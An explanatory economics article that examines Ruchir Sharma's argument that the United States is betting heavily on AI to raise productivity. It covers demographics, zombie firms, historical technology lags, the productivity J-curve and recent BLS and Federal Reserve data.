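# Ruchir Sharma on whether AI will raise US productivity enough to justify the spending

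## Growth arithmetic: why Sharma thinks the United States needs a productivity boost

Ruchir Sharma thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is a real and important technology, that most of its effect on American productivity is still to come, and that the United States has already staked too much on it. He chairs Rockefeller International, founded the investment firm Breakout Capital and writes a column for the Financial Times. Before that he spent 25 years at Morgan Stanley, where he headed emerging-market investing.

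In an interview on 9 January 2026, Sharma said AI was going to have "a huge productivity effect", but he was concerned about how the companies building it would earn a return on their spending (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). His reasons for thinking the United States needs that effect long predate the AI boom and come from an argument about how fast an economy can grow when its workforce is not growing.

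The argument needs a few definitions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more or better equipment, and also when firms find better ways of using what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The difference matters for AI, because a company that buys a great many computers can raise its output per hour without any gain in TFP. Potential growth is the rate at which an economy can grow without overheating, and a simple sum gives a fair approximation of it:

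potential growth ≈ workforce growth + labour productivity growth

Total output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates when both are small. Sharma usually uses the number of working-age people and output per worker instead. Both methods give the same growth rate if the share of working-age people with jobs and the length of the working week don't change.

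### Workers and robots

In *The Demographics of Stagnation*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sharma (2016) argued that slower workforce growth helped explain why the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis was the weakest since the Second World War. He thought economists had largely overlooked this and blamed debt, inequality and excess caution instead. The world's labour force had grown by 1.8 per cent a year between 1960 and 2005, but by only 1.1 per cent a year since. In the United States the rate had dropped from 1.7 to 0.5 per cent. He estimated that each percentage-point drop in population growth would eventually reduce economic growth by about a percentage point. He also attributed much of America's lead over other rich countries to demography, because for 30 years its working-age population had grown twice as fast as those of France and Britain, and ten times as fast as Japan's.

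To test the link, he examined 698 decade-long periods since 1960 for which countries had figures on both population and gross domestic product (GDP). The working-age population shrank in 38 of them, and GDP growth in those periods averaged 1.5 per cent a year. Only three of the 38 (about 8 per cent) had a boom, with growth of 6 per cent or more, and all three were in small countries recovering from political turmoil. Booms were more common when the workforce grew quickly, but they were not guaranteed. More than 60 per cent of all the periods had working-age population growth above 2 per cent, and only a quarter of those reached 6 per cent GDP growth.

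The gap is large, but it is a correlation across very different countries, and the United States could not expect a 6 per cent boom with or without immigrants. The average for the shrinking countries also looks better per head. If their output rose by 1.5 per cent a year while their working-age population fell, output per working-age person rose by more than that, which is respectable for a rich country. Demography held back the size of these economies more than the earnings of the people working in them. The size of the economy still matters to a government with large debts and many pensioners, because it pays for both out of total income.

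Sharma developed the same theme in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of Nations*. Barron's (2016) reported that he now thought 1.5 per cent annual growth, instead of more than 3, was a reasonable benchmark for rich countries such as the United States. He repeated the demographic point in a 2025 podcast. According to New India Abroad's *Indian American investor says global markets outperforming US*, he called demographics the "really underappreciated" part of America's advantage and said that it was now changing.

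Robots might make up some of the shortfall. Sharma ended the Foreign Affairs essay with the possibility that they would come just in time, and he expanded on this idea that December in a Washington Post article, *Robots won’t kill the workforce. They’ll save the global economy*, which NDTV republished. He suggested that economists might one day count robots as another pool of labour, alongside immigrants, women and the elderly. At the time, industry worldwide employed about 320 million people and used only 1.6 million robots, most of which did a single task such as turning a bolt.

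In the official statistics, though, robots count as capital, not workers, so their contribution appears as higher output per hour for the remaining human workers. Predicting that robots will replace missing workers therefore means predicting faster growth in labour productivity, and the same goes for AI.

### Easy money and weak productivity

Productivity growth had been slowing as well. Sharma's 2024 book, *What Went Wrong with Capitalism*, traces the decline across the developed world. In *First World Problems* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), his review of the book, William Bernstein reports that growth fell from 2 or 3 per cent a year after the war to about 1 per cent. The slowdown continued through decades of rapid technical progress, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox, after the Nobel laureate Robert Solow.

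Sharma's explanation is that too much capital is poorly invested. In his account, governments and central banks pumped out more money than markets could invest well and rescued firms that should have failed. He calls the results "powerful oligopolies and pathetic zombies", in a passage quoted in Morris's (2024) review of *What Went Wrong with Capitalism*. A zombie company earns too little to cover the interest on its debt and survives by borrowing more. It ties up workers, premises and credit that a better firm could use, so average productivity suffers even if nobody gets worse at their job. The oligopolies squeeze the small and medium-sized companies that he believes used to drive productivity growth. In a McKinsey interview about the book, *Ruchir Sharma on the pitfalls and promise of the capitalist system*, he put zombies at nearly 20 per cent of American companies, up from 2 to 3 per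 cent in the 1990s.

Reviewers disagreed about Sharma's argument. Bernstein found his criticism of cheap money convincing but his chapters on regulation weak, while Publishers Weekly called the case in *What Went Wrong with Capitalism* unpersuasive. From the left, The Brooklyn Rail's *Make Capitalism Great Again?* (2024) objected that Sharma blames rulers' failure of nerve for problems that Marxists would attribute to the structure of capitalism.

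The economist Luigi Zingales pressed Sharma harder on how easy money slows productivity, in a podcast that Chicago Booth Review transcribed as *America's Addiction to Easy Money* (2024). Zingales accepted that easy money may slow productivity by keeping inefficient firms alive, and gave Boeing as an example, but he did not accept that it created monopolies. He argued that lower interest rates most help small firms that previously could not borrow, and that Walmart came to dominate the country through better logistics at a time when money was not easy.

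The timing is also a problem for Sharma's argument. He traces the bailout habit to the 1984 rescue of the bank Continental Illinois, but America's one burst of fast productivity growth since the 1970s came well after that. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, puts growth during that burst at roughly 3 per cent a year. Sharma could reply that zombie firms were still rare in the 1990s. His theory holds up better on zombie firms than on monopolies.

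If Sharma is right about the cause, new technology may not solve the problem. AI may make a good firm better, but it does nothing by itself to close a bad one and free its capital. Sharma made this connection himself when McKinsey's interviewer asked whether AI would drive productivity regardless. He called it "a fair bet" that AI would help, but said smartphones and cloud computing should have helped too. Productivity growth had declined anyway, and he blamed government intervention for working against these technologies. So in 2024 he saw AI pushing productivity up and bad policy pushing it down, but he didn't estimate which effect would be larger.

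Sharma's argument about oligopolies also implies that the gains from AI will spread through the rest of the economy more slowly than they otherwise would. In the book, he accuses the big technology companies of using their cash to stifle smaller rivals, and these companies lead the AI build-out. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the five largest at $380 billion in 2025.

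### The "magic fix" column

By the autumn of 2025, Sharma was writing less about what holds productivity back and more about how heavily the United States was counting on it. Jason Ma's Fortune article *AI is becoming the ‘magic fix’ as America places ‘one big bet’* (2025) reports that Sharma, in his Financial Times column of 5 October, described AI as a "magic fix" for a range of American problems. He used the phrase ironically to describe what investors had come to believe because they expected much faster productivity growth.

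The first problem was falling immigration. Net immigration had exceeded 3 million in 2023, and Sharma expected only about 400,000 in 2025, an unprecedented drop. He estimated that this could cut the country's growth potential by more than 20 per cent. Investors were unconcerned, he wrote, because they thought AI would make human labour less necessary.

They were similarly calm about public debt, which had reached 100 per cent of GDP and was still climbing, because faster growth would make it easier to carry. Sharma thought bond prices reflected this confidence, because yields had surged in Japan, France and Britain even though all three run smaller deficits than the United States. A productivity boom would also ease the inflationary pressure from tariffs and other costs, since a company whose workers produce more can pay them more without raising its prices. Wilkins, in *The Entire Economy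 Now Depends on the AI Industry Not Fumbling*, also quotes the column as saying that investors "appear convinced" that nobody can match America's lead in AI. Sharma concluded that AI had "better deliver".

In an illustrative example with round numbers, potential growth is 2.0 per cent a year, with 0.5 percentage points coming from the workforce and 1.5 from productivity. If the fall in immigration removes a fifth of the total, productivity growth would have to rise by 0.4 points, to 1.9 per cent, to offset that loss alone.

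| Illustration (per cent a year) | Workforce growth | Labour productivity growth | Potential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in immigration | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| After it, with productivity unchanged | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| After it, with the loss made good | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Productivity has to grow by 1.9 per cent instead of 1.5, an acceleration of more than a quarter, just to keep economic growth where it was. The assumed loss of 0.4 points of labour force growth seems reasonable. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 0.4 points is some 680,000 workers a year, well within a fall of 2.6 million in net immigration. The table may even understate the effect on growth, because it assumes that immigration affects only the number of workers. Sharma pointed out in 2016, as Barron's reported, that 30 per cent of the workforce in Silicon Valley was foreign-born,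 and losing such workers could lower productivity growth too.

A rate of 1.9 per cent is within reach. According to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, calculates that US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019, though he credits AI with only part of it. The economist Nouriel Roubini is much less worried than Sharma. He supposes that technology might lift American growth from 2 to 4 per cent, and thinks that even draconian limits on trade and migration would cost half a point at most. That half point is close to Sharma's figure, since a fifth of 2 per cent is 0.4. The two men roughly agree on the potential loss but differ over how much of it AI will offset. Roubini's extra two points are a supposition, larger than anything in the record Furman describes.

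The debt is harder to fix. Alongside the column, Ma cites an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's non-partisan budget forecaster. If productivity grew by an extra 0.5 percentage points a year for 30 years, publicly held debt would be 113 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 per cent. The extra growth would make the economy about 16 per cent larger after three decades, which on its own would lower the ratio only to about 134 per cent. The rest of the reduction presumably comes mostly from lower borrowing, because a larger economy generates more tax revenue. Even this large improvement would leave the debt ratio higher than it is today.

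In the illustration, making up for lost workers takes 0.4 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. A boost of half a point would therefore leave only 0.1 points to bring down the debt, unless the budget forecast already allows for the drop in immigration. Investors who expect AI to both make up for the missing immigrants and repair the public finances are counting on a boost closer to a full point a year, for decades.

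### Too few workers or too few jobs

Sharma has never shared the main public fear about AI, that it will leave too few jobs. In the Washington Post article he noted that the number of cashiers grew after supermarkets brought in scanners, and that job markets were especially strong in Germany, Japan and South Korea, the industrial countries with the most robots. In a July 2026 interview with Jayanth Jacob (2026), *AI won’t kill jobs, only professions*, he said that each technological revolution destroys some professions and creates new ones, and that people notice only the destruction. He also said that AI was in a bubble and that he was "a huge believer" in the technology.

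Sharma supported his view of jobs with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. If AI lets an accountant do twice as much in an hour, accounting becomes cheaper, and clients may want more than twice as much of it, though they may not. This effect could protect employment as a whole only if it occurred across a great deal of work at once.

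Sharma believes AI will only move people from one profession to another. If so, labour stays scarce, and the lost growth in the workforce is a real loss that higher output per hour has to make up for. Lower immigration would hardly matter, as investors assume, if AI made human labour less necessary, but then people would also be right to fear for their jobs.

That in turn depends on displaced workers finding other work. A firm that makes the same amount with a tenth fewer staff raises its output per hour by 11 per cent, but the economy produces nothing extra until those people are working elsewhere. In 2016 Sharma imagined robots filling the jobs of retiring farmers. But a language model that drafts contracts does not fill vacancies in fruit picking or house building, and the office workers it displaces may be slow to move into those jobs.

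## Historical comparison: how long new technologies take to raise productivity

Sharma expects AI to raise productivity later than investors want. In early December 2025 he discussed AI with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in the podcast episode *When will the AI bubble burst?*. Asked how much of the recent improvement in productivity came from AI, he answered "Very little as yet", according to Visit in Rajasthan's *AI boom or bubble*. He said that adoption had barely begun and that nobody knew yet what AI would end up doing. He compared AI with the internet revolution of the late 1990s, saying "the big bump in productivity really happened later".

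Sharma gave a longer history in his Foreign Affairs essay of 13 October 2026. Steam engines spread in the 19th century and electricity in the early 20th, but neither reached its full potential until countries had built railways, roads and power grids decades later. Companies could buy computers starting in the 1950s, but computers did little for economic growth until the internet connected them in the 1990s. Huxiu, a Chinese website that ran a translation, sums up his forecast as saying that AI's productivity gains may take decades to appear.

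In December 2025 Sharma said only that it was too early to expect much productivity growth from AI. By November 2026, after interest rates had risen, he was arguing that the gains would not come in time to rescue the boom. He made this argument in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic as *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي لن تصمد أمام ارتفاع أسعار الفائدة* ("The AI boom will not withstand higher interest rates"). To escape the damage, he wrote, the economy would need AI to raise productivity enormously and very fast, so that growth took off, the debt ratio fell and interest rates came back down, and he called this magical thinking.

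### How the delay arises

Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies: firms can use them across most of the economy but must make other changes before productivity rises. Part of the delay is arithmetic. The IMF (2025) points out that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity growth much. If a technology adds 4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in industries that produce 5 per cent of output, the whole economy gains only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

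Most of the rest comes from reorganisation. The economic historian Paul David described how this worked in factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American industry began to electrify in the 1880s, but economists find no measurable effect on overall productivity until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, whether or not that suited the work.

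Many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. Their factories became only a little more efficient, according to an Economist article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The large gain came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

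That meant a new layout, often a new building, and retrained workers. It also depended on cheap small motors and cheap alternating current. The San Francisco Fed (2026) noted in a speech that the cheap current came partly from the power plant at Niagara Falls. And an owner whose steam-powered factory still made money had little reason to tear it down early.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this kind of reorganisation distorts productivity statistics. Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but mostly leave out the time staff spend learning to work differently, which is also an investment and may cost more than the machine. While firms do this uncounted work, they produce more than the figures show, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later the new methods raise output, but the figures leave out the earlier investment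 behind it, so productivity growth looks better than it is. On a graph the result is a dip followed by a climb, roughly the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 hours of labour a week and makes one unit of goods an hour. It then spends some of those hours redesigning its work.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours reorganising | Goods per production hour | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
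|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 92 | 8 | 1.00 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 1.05 | 96.6 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 96 | 4 | 1.10 | 105.6 | 110.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 115.0 | 115.0 |

The last column values each hour of reorganisation at the goods it could have produced instead. Total hours never change, so measured output also tracks labour productivity. Measured productivity drops by 8 per cent in the first year, though nobody has become worse at their job. It then rises by 5.0, 9.3 and 8.9 per cent, while growth in the last column never exceeds 5 per cent. About half of the measured growth in the last two years comes from people going back to making goods. The firm doesn't make up the goods it gave up at the start until the fourth year.

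Flat productivity figures fit a J-curve just as well as they fit a technology that doesn't do much. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, allowed for both possibilities in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that perhaps AI has a J-curve and "Maybe not." Brynjolfsson thinks the upward part of the curve has begun, although the national figures since 2019 have other possible explanations. Data on individual firms provide a better test. Stephen Messer, who founded the AI company Collective[i], cites evidence of a J-curve in early industrial uses of AI from a 2025 Census Bureau working paper (Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*). That paper is about manufacturers, though, while most of the present excitement is about office work.

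### Computers were slow, the internet was not

Sharma's internet example does not fit the official figures very well. Frey, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts US productivity growth at roughly 3 per cent from the late 1990s into the early 2000s. This burst began during the dotcom boom, within a few years of the first popular web browsers, and outlasted the crash in technology shares that began in 2000 before fading.

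Sharma could still be right that most of the productivity gain came after the crash, since an average over the whole period doesn't show when the gain occurred. But output per hour can also rise after a crash because firms cut staff faster than production, which has little to do with the internet.

His claim about computers is better supported. In July 1987, some three decades after companies began buying computers, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Messer notes that productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. Measured from the 1950s, the lag was about 40 years, much the same as for electricity.

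The October essay is also hard to reconcile with what Sharma told Tangen. If the internet was what let computers raise growth in the 1990s, then the internet itself had an effect almost at once, because offices were already full of computers. How soon AI raises productivity therefore depends a lot on whether it is more like the computer, a new kind of machine that firms have to reorganise around, or the internet, which made equipment that people already owned much more useful.

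The internet example still shows that productivity growth can continue after share prices collapse. Like Sharma, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI could be both a bubble and a real economic gain. He told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was probably a bubble but was also likely to raise productivity significantly.

Ming Lu, a senior advisory partner at the private equity firm KKR, is gloomier about the record than Sharma. He argues that five decades of digital innovation brought adoption without productivity, and that AI's payoff will probably take decades too (Lu (2026), in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet*). This underrates computers, because even a temporary rise in productivity growth has a lasting effect. If growth rises from 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for ten years and then drops back to 1.5,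 output per hour ends up about 16 per cent higher than it would have been. The Congressional Budget Office's scenario of an extra half a point a year for 30 years, which would greatly ease the public debt, adds the same 16 per cent.

So AI would need to produce only one more burst of growth like the last one, not a permanent increase, provided the burst came soon. If it started in 2045, the government would first have to borrow for two decades. But such bursts are rare, and the longer trend has been downward. Frey (2025) reports in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle* that labour productivity growth in advanced economies has more than halved since the 1990s, to about 0.8 per cent a year.

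### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

Sharma's own Foreign Affairs essay contains some of the best evidence against his comparison. He grants that commercial AI reached people almost overnight, because most already had a computer or a smartphone. Less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, about 30 per cent of Americans were using AI. He puts this at five times the share that smartphones, the internet or electricity had reached at the same stage, which would be about 6 per cent. AI companies were also earning three times as much as internet, cloud and mobile-app companies had at the same stage.

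These numbers are remarkable, but they mostly measure how easy AI is to start using. It was also fairly easy to replace a steam engine with an electric motor. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft the same weekly report for the same meeting has similarly changed a tool without changing how the work is organised. Many of the 30 per cent may also be using AI at home, which doesn't raise output per hour at work.

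Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the IMF, has found that language models can write referee reports on his research papers that rival those of human referees. But he thinks it is far from clear how widely and quickly AI will spread (Rajan 2026, *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*). A journal could have such a report within minutes, but researchers would wait nearly as long as before if the editors still took months to decide.

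Still, it is easier to change an editorial process than to rebuild a factory. Buildings last for decades, while a company can rewrite its approval rules in a month if its managers agree, which is a good reason to expect a lag well short of 40 years. Messer expects AI to show up in the productivity data in five to eight years, compared with the fifteen he allows for computers. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is between late 2027 and late 2030. He says companies that get AI wrong at first now fix their mistakes in weeks instead of years. But he sells AI to businesses, and he is describing companies in his own network.

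AI is also improving much faster than motors did, and it has begun to contribute to its own improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Nothing similar happened with steam or electricity, so if this trend continues, the historical record may be a poor guide. An AI agent that can use a firm's existing software and follow its existing procedures, as a new employee would, might not need the firm to reorganise much.

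Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. If a hospital needs two years to approve a new way of working, a better model every few weeks doesn't shorten that time, and could lengthen it if the hospital keeps postponing the redesign to wait for the next model.

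AI seems unlikely to take decades to raise productivity, because the computers, phones and networks it runs on are already in place. Firms had nothing comparable when they first electrified. But firms today still have to change how they work, so a wait of several years would not be surprising.

### A gain that stays small

All of this assumes that a large gain lies at the end of the wait, and Frey, in his May 2026 article, doubts that it does. Computers, he argues, automated calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong number that somebody had typed in, but it did not make up its own arithmetic. AI produces the finished work itself, such as text or code, and it can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Somebody who knows the subject then has to check it, and that person's time is just what AI was supposed to save. He calls this the verification tax:

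net gain = time saved in producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right

If a memo takes a lawyer an hour to write, and AI cuts this to 10 minutes but adds 45 minutes of checking, the lawyer saves 5 minutes, or about 8 per cent. Skipping the checks is risky. Frey mentions an emergency court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with invented citations, which opposing lawyers spotted before the firm did. He expects mistakes to do more damage as AI agents start to move money and change code on their own. He also worries that firms will hire and train fewer junior staff, and so run short of people who know enough to check AI's work.

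As evidence, he contrasts two studies. In customer support, where the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent on average. It helped novices most and the most experienced workers very little. In a randomised trial, experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer when they had AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But the developers used tools from early 2025, and AI has become far better at programming since, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. Better models make fewer mistakes, and software can often test the code they write.

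The broader argument has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the size of the eventual gain depends on how much of the economy's work is easy to check, and much of the work in law, medicine and management is hard to check.

In a November 2026 interview with MoneyWeek, Frey was still warning against expecting miracles from AI (Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*). But his proposed remedy brings him closer to Sharma than his conclusion suggests. He wants audit trails, records of where each claim came from and clear standards for checking, and he thinks AI's potential will remain limited until regulators, insurers, professions and courts catch up. These changes all require slow, uncounted investment of the kind that produces a J-curve.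 The two disagree mainly about what happens afterwards. A firm pays for reorganisation once, but it pays for checking every time it uses AI, and if checking stays expensive, waiting longer will not make the gain much bigger.

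## Productivity statistics and company surveys: what has shown up so far

In December 2025, Sharma said that AI explained very little of the recent improvement in American productivity. Since then he has talked mostly about expectations, and in July 2026 he told Jacob that the world risked overestimating AI's power to transform the economy. Government statisticians have meanwhile published most of another year of data, and economists disagree about how to interpret it.

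### Two measures that disagree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports labour productivity every quarter for nonfarm businesses, which make up most of the private economy. Its preliminary figures of 5 November 2026 put third-quarter growth at an annualised 3.6 per cent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annualised rate assumes that a quarter's growth continues for a full year, so the actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9 per cent. Growth over the previous year, which is a steadier guide, was 2.1 per cent, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

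The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a figure that looks much worse. It adjusts its estimate of TFP for utilisation, meaning how hard firms are running the workers and machines they already have. If a half-empty restaurant fills up, each waiter serves more meals an hour, but nobody has found a better way of serving them. The adjustment should leave out gains of this kind. The bank's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated on 10 August, estimates that utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a first estimate of 2.2 per cent for labour productivity growth over the same year.

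Both can be right, because labour productivity includes several things that adjusted TFP leaves out:

labour productivity growth = adjusted TFP growth + change in utilisation + contribution of more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce

Averaging the San Francisco Fed's quarterly figures gives this breakdown:

| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
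| Harder use of workers and machines | +1.5 |
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce (the remainder) | +0.9 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 |

The total is 2.0 instead of 2.2 partly because the two institutions cover slightly different sets of businesses. On these figures, firms raised output per hour by using their existing workers and equipment more intensively and by buying more equipment. They cannot keep increasing that intensity indefinitely, and they have to pay for the new equipment. But some of that equipment is for AI, so AI may have contributed to the growth in output per hour even if adjusted TFP fell.

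The fall is also hard to take too literally. Adjusted TFP dropped at an annualised rate of more than 2 per cent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, which would mean that American business became about 1 per cent less efficient in six months. Firms do not lose know-how that quickly. Utilisation has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly, and an estimate that is too high makes adjusted TFP too low. Reorganisation work that the statistics do not count, as in a J-curve, would also lower it.

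Labour productivity and TFP are easy to confuse. In his May 2026 article, Frey contrasted headline growth of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 with 0.2 per cent on what he called a cleaner measure of labour productivity. But he linked to the San Francisco Fed's TFP page, and his description fits adjusted TFP. The page now lists annualised growth for that quarter as 2.3 per cent in labour productivity and 0.3 per cent in adjusted TFP.

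Frey also compared a quarterly figure with an annual one. Headline labour productivity rose by 2.5 per cent over the full year, according to a BLS release reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The proper comparison is therefore 2.5 per cent with 0.2 per cent, a wider gap than Frey's. He was right that the adjusted measure showed little technological progress, but output per hour was growing at a healthy rate.

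In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the headline figure for that quarter at 2.8 per cent, one percentage point higher than the later estimate. That revision is larger than any effect AI could plausibly have had in three months.

### The case that the gain has arrived

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, one of the economists behind the J-curve, made the best-known case for optimism in the Financial Times in February 2026. He wrote that the AI take-off was "finally visible". As Fortune reported, he relied on revised job figures, which showed that employers had added far fewer workers in 2025 than previously thought. Output had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen faster. He estimated productivity growth of 2.7 per cent for 2025, about twice the average of the previous decade.

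The fourth quarter was weaker than forecasters had expected, and the BLS put labour productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 per cent. In the first quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, which Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, described as a revival, but by the third quarter the yearly rate was back to 2.1 per cent.

Optimists have tended to make too much of single good quarters. When productivity grew at an annualised 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the research firm Capital Economics saw lasting benefits from AI well beyond data-centre investment. In the same note, it reported that productivity had grown only 1.9 per cent over 12 months because the year had started badly.

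Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that private nonfarm productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson's co-author Andrew McAfee quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged about 2.2 per cent for almost seven years, so Brynjolfsson would lose only if it averaged less than roughly 1 per cent for the rest of the decade. He is likely to win, but AI is not part of the terms, and some of the years that count in his favour came before ChatGPT.

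*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the current data look nothing like those from the internet boom. Output grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3 per cent, and productivity rose with it. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, but in those years the economy was weak and firms were slow to hire.

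Output grew by about 2.5 per cent a year over the three years to 2025, more slowly than in the 1990s. But the comparison is unfair to the optimists, because employment has hardly grown. With so few extra workers, the economy could match the output growth of the 1990s only if productivity grew far faster than it did then. Slow output growth therefore doesn't rule out a technology boom when the workforce has stopped growing, which is the situation that worries Sharma.

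In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, they estimate the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period at 57 per cent based on labour productivity, but only 21 per cent based on adjusted total factor productivity.

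They then ran the model on data ending in 1997 to see how the internet boom would have looked at the time. The signals were mixed then too. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic reading. Today's mixed figures are therefore as compatible with the early part of a boom as with a temporary rise, and the model cannot identify AI as the cause. Adjusted TFP has also fallen since the data in their model ended, which weakens the parallel with 1997.

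A longer average smooths out much of the quarterly noise. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, an analysis from the same bank, compares three periods:

| Average growth (per cent a year) | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Contribution of better technology (TFP) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

US labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but better technology accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Most of the rest comes from investment and more intensive use of existing resources. There is little sign so far of technological progress like that of the internet boom, when technology contributed 2 points a year.

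### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Furman's estimate of AI's contribution so far fits Sharma's description, "very little", though Furman sounds much more cheerful. In July 2026 he told Feng that AI had probably added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019. At the average growth rate he gives, 2.1 per cent a year, output per hour rose by more than 14 per cent over that period, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the increase.

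Furman thinks AI still affects the American economy mainly through demand, because building data centres creates jobs and pushes up prices. But he expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, which is the average Li finds since 2023. In effect, he expects the recent pace to continue and AI to become its cause.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025. He said TFP had fallen in 2026, meaning that the same workers with the same equipment were producing less. The San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted figures, published a few weeks later, support his claim about 2026, but without the adjustment TFP was almost flat in the first half of the year. His claim about 2024 and 2025 is too strong, because *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* reports TFP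 growth of 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. That growth was modest, with no clear break when AI arrived. Mihov also pointed to a slowdown in labour productivity, which the strong third quarter has since interrupted.

If AI were behind the improvement, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Li checks this by comparing each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. According to Census Bureau surveys, firms in professional services, information, finance and education use AI the most. The contribution of professional services rose more than that of any other industry, but the contributions of the other three did not rise. This is better evidence than a national average, because a general upturn would not be concentrated in the industries that use AI most. But it rests on only four industries, and other changes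 after the pandemic could easily hide a small effect.

Torsten Slok of Apollo looks at profits instead. He found that profit margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15 to 25 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed at around 10 per cent (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). Slok concludes that the gains from AI are visible only in the technology sector. Elsewhere, regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures slow firms down.

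Margins are a poor measure of productivity, though. If every insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling a claim, competition may force them all to cut their premiums, which benefits customers but leaves the insurers' margins where they started. High margins at technology companies may come from selling AI equipment and services to other firms, which is weak evidence that the buyers have become more productive. Slok's figures are more useful for judging whether firms will keep paying for AI than whether it raises productivity.

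The Nobel laureate Michael Spence argues in *Now you see it, now you don't* (in Khanna, 2026) that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. GDP leaves out a great deal because it mostly counts what people pay for. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a tenancy agreement instead of paying a lawyer may be better off, but GDP falls by the lawyer's fee.

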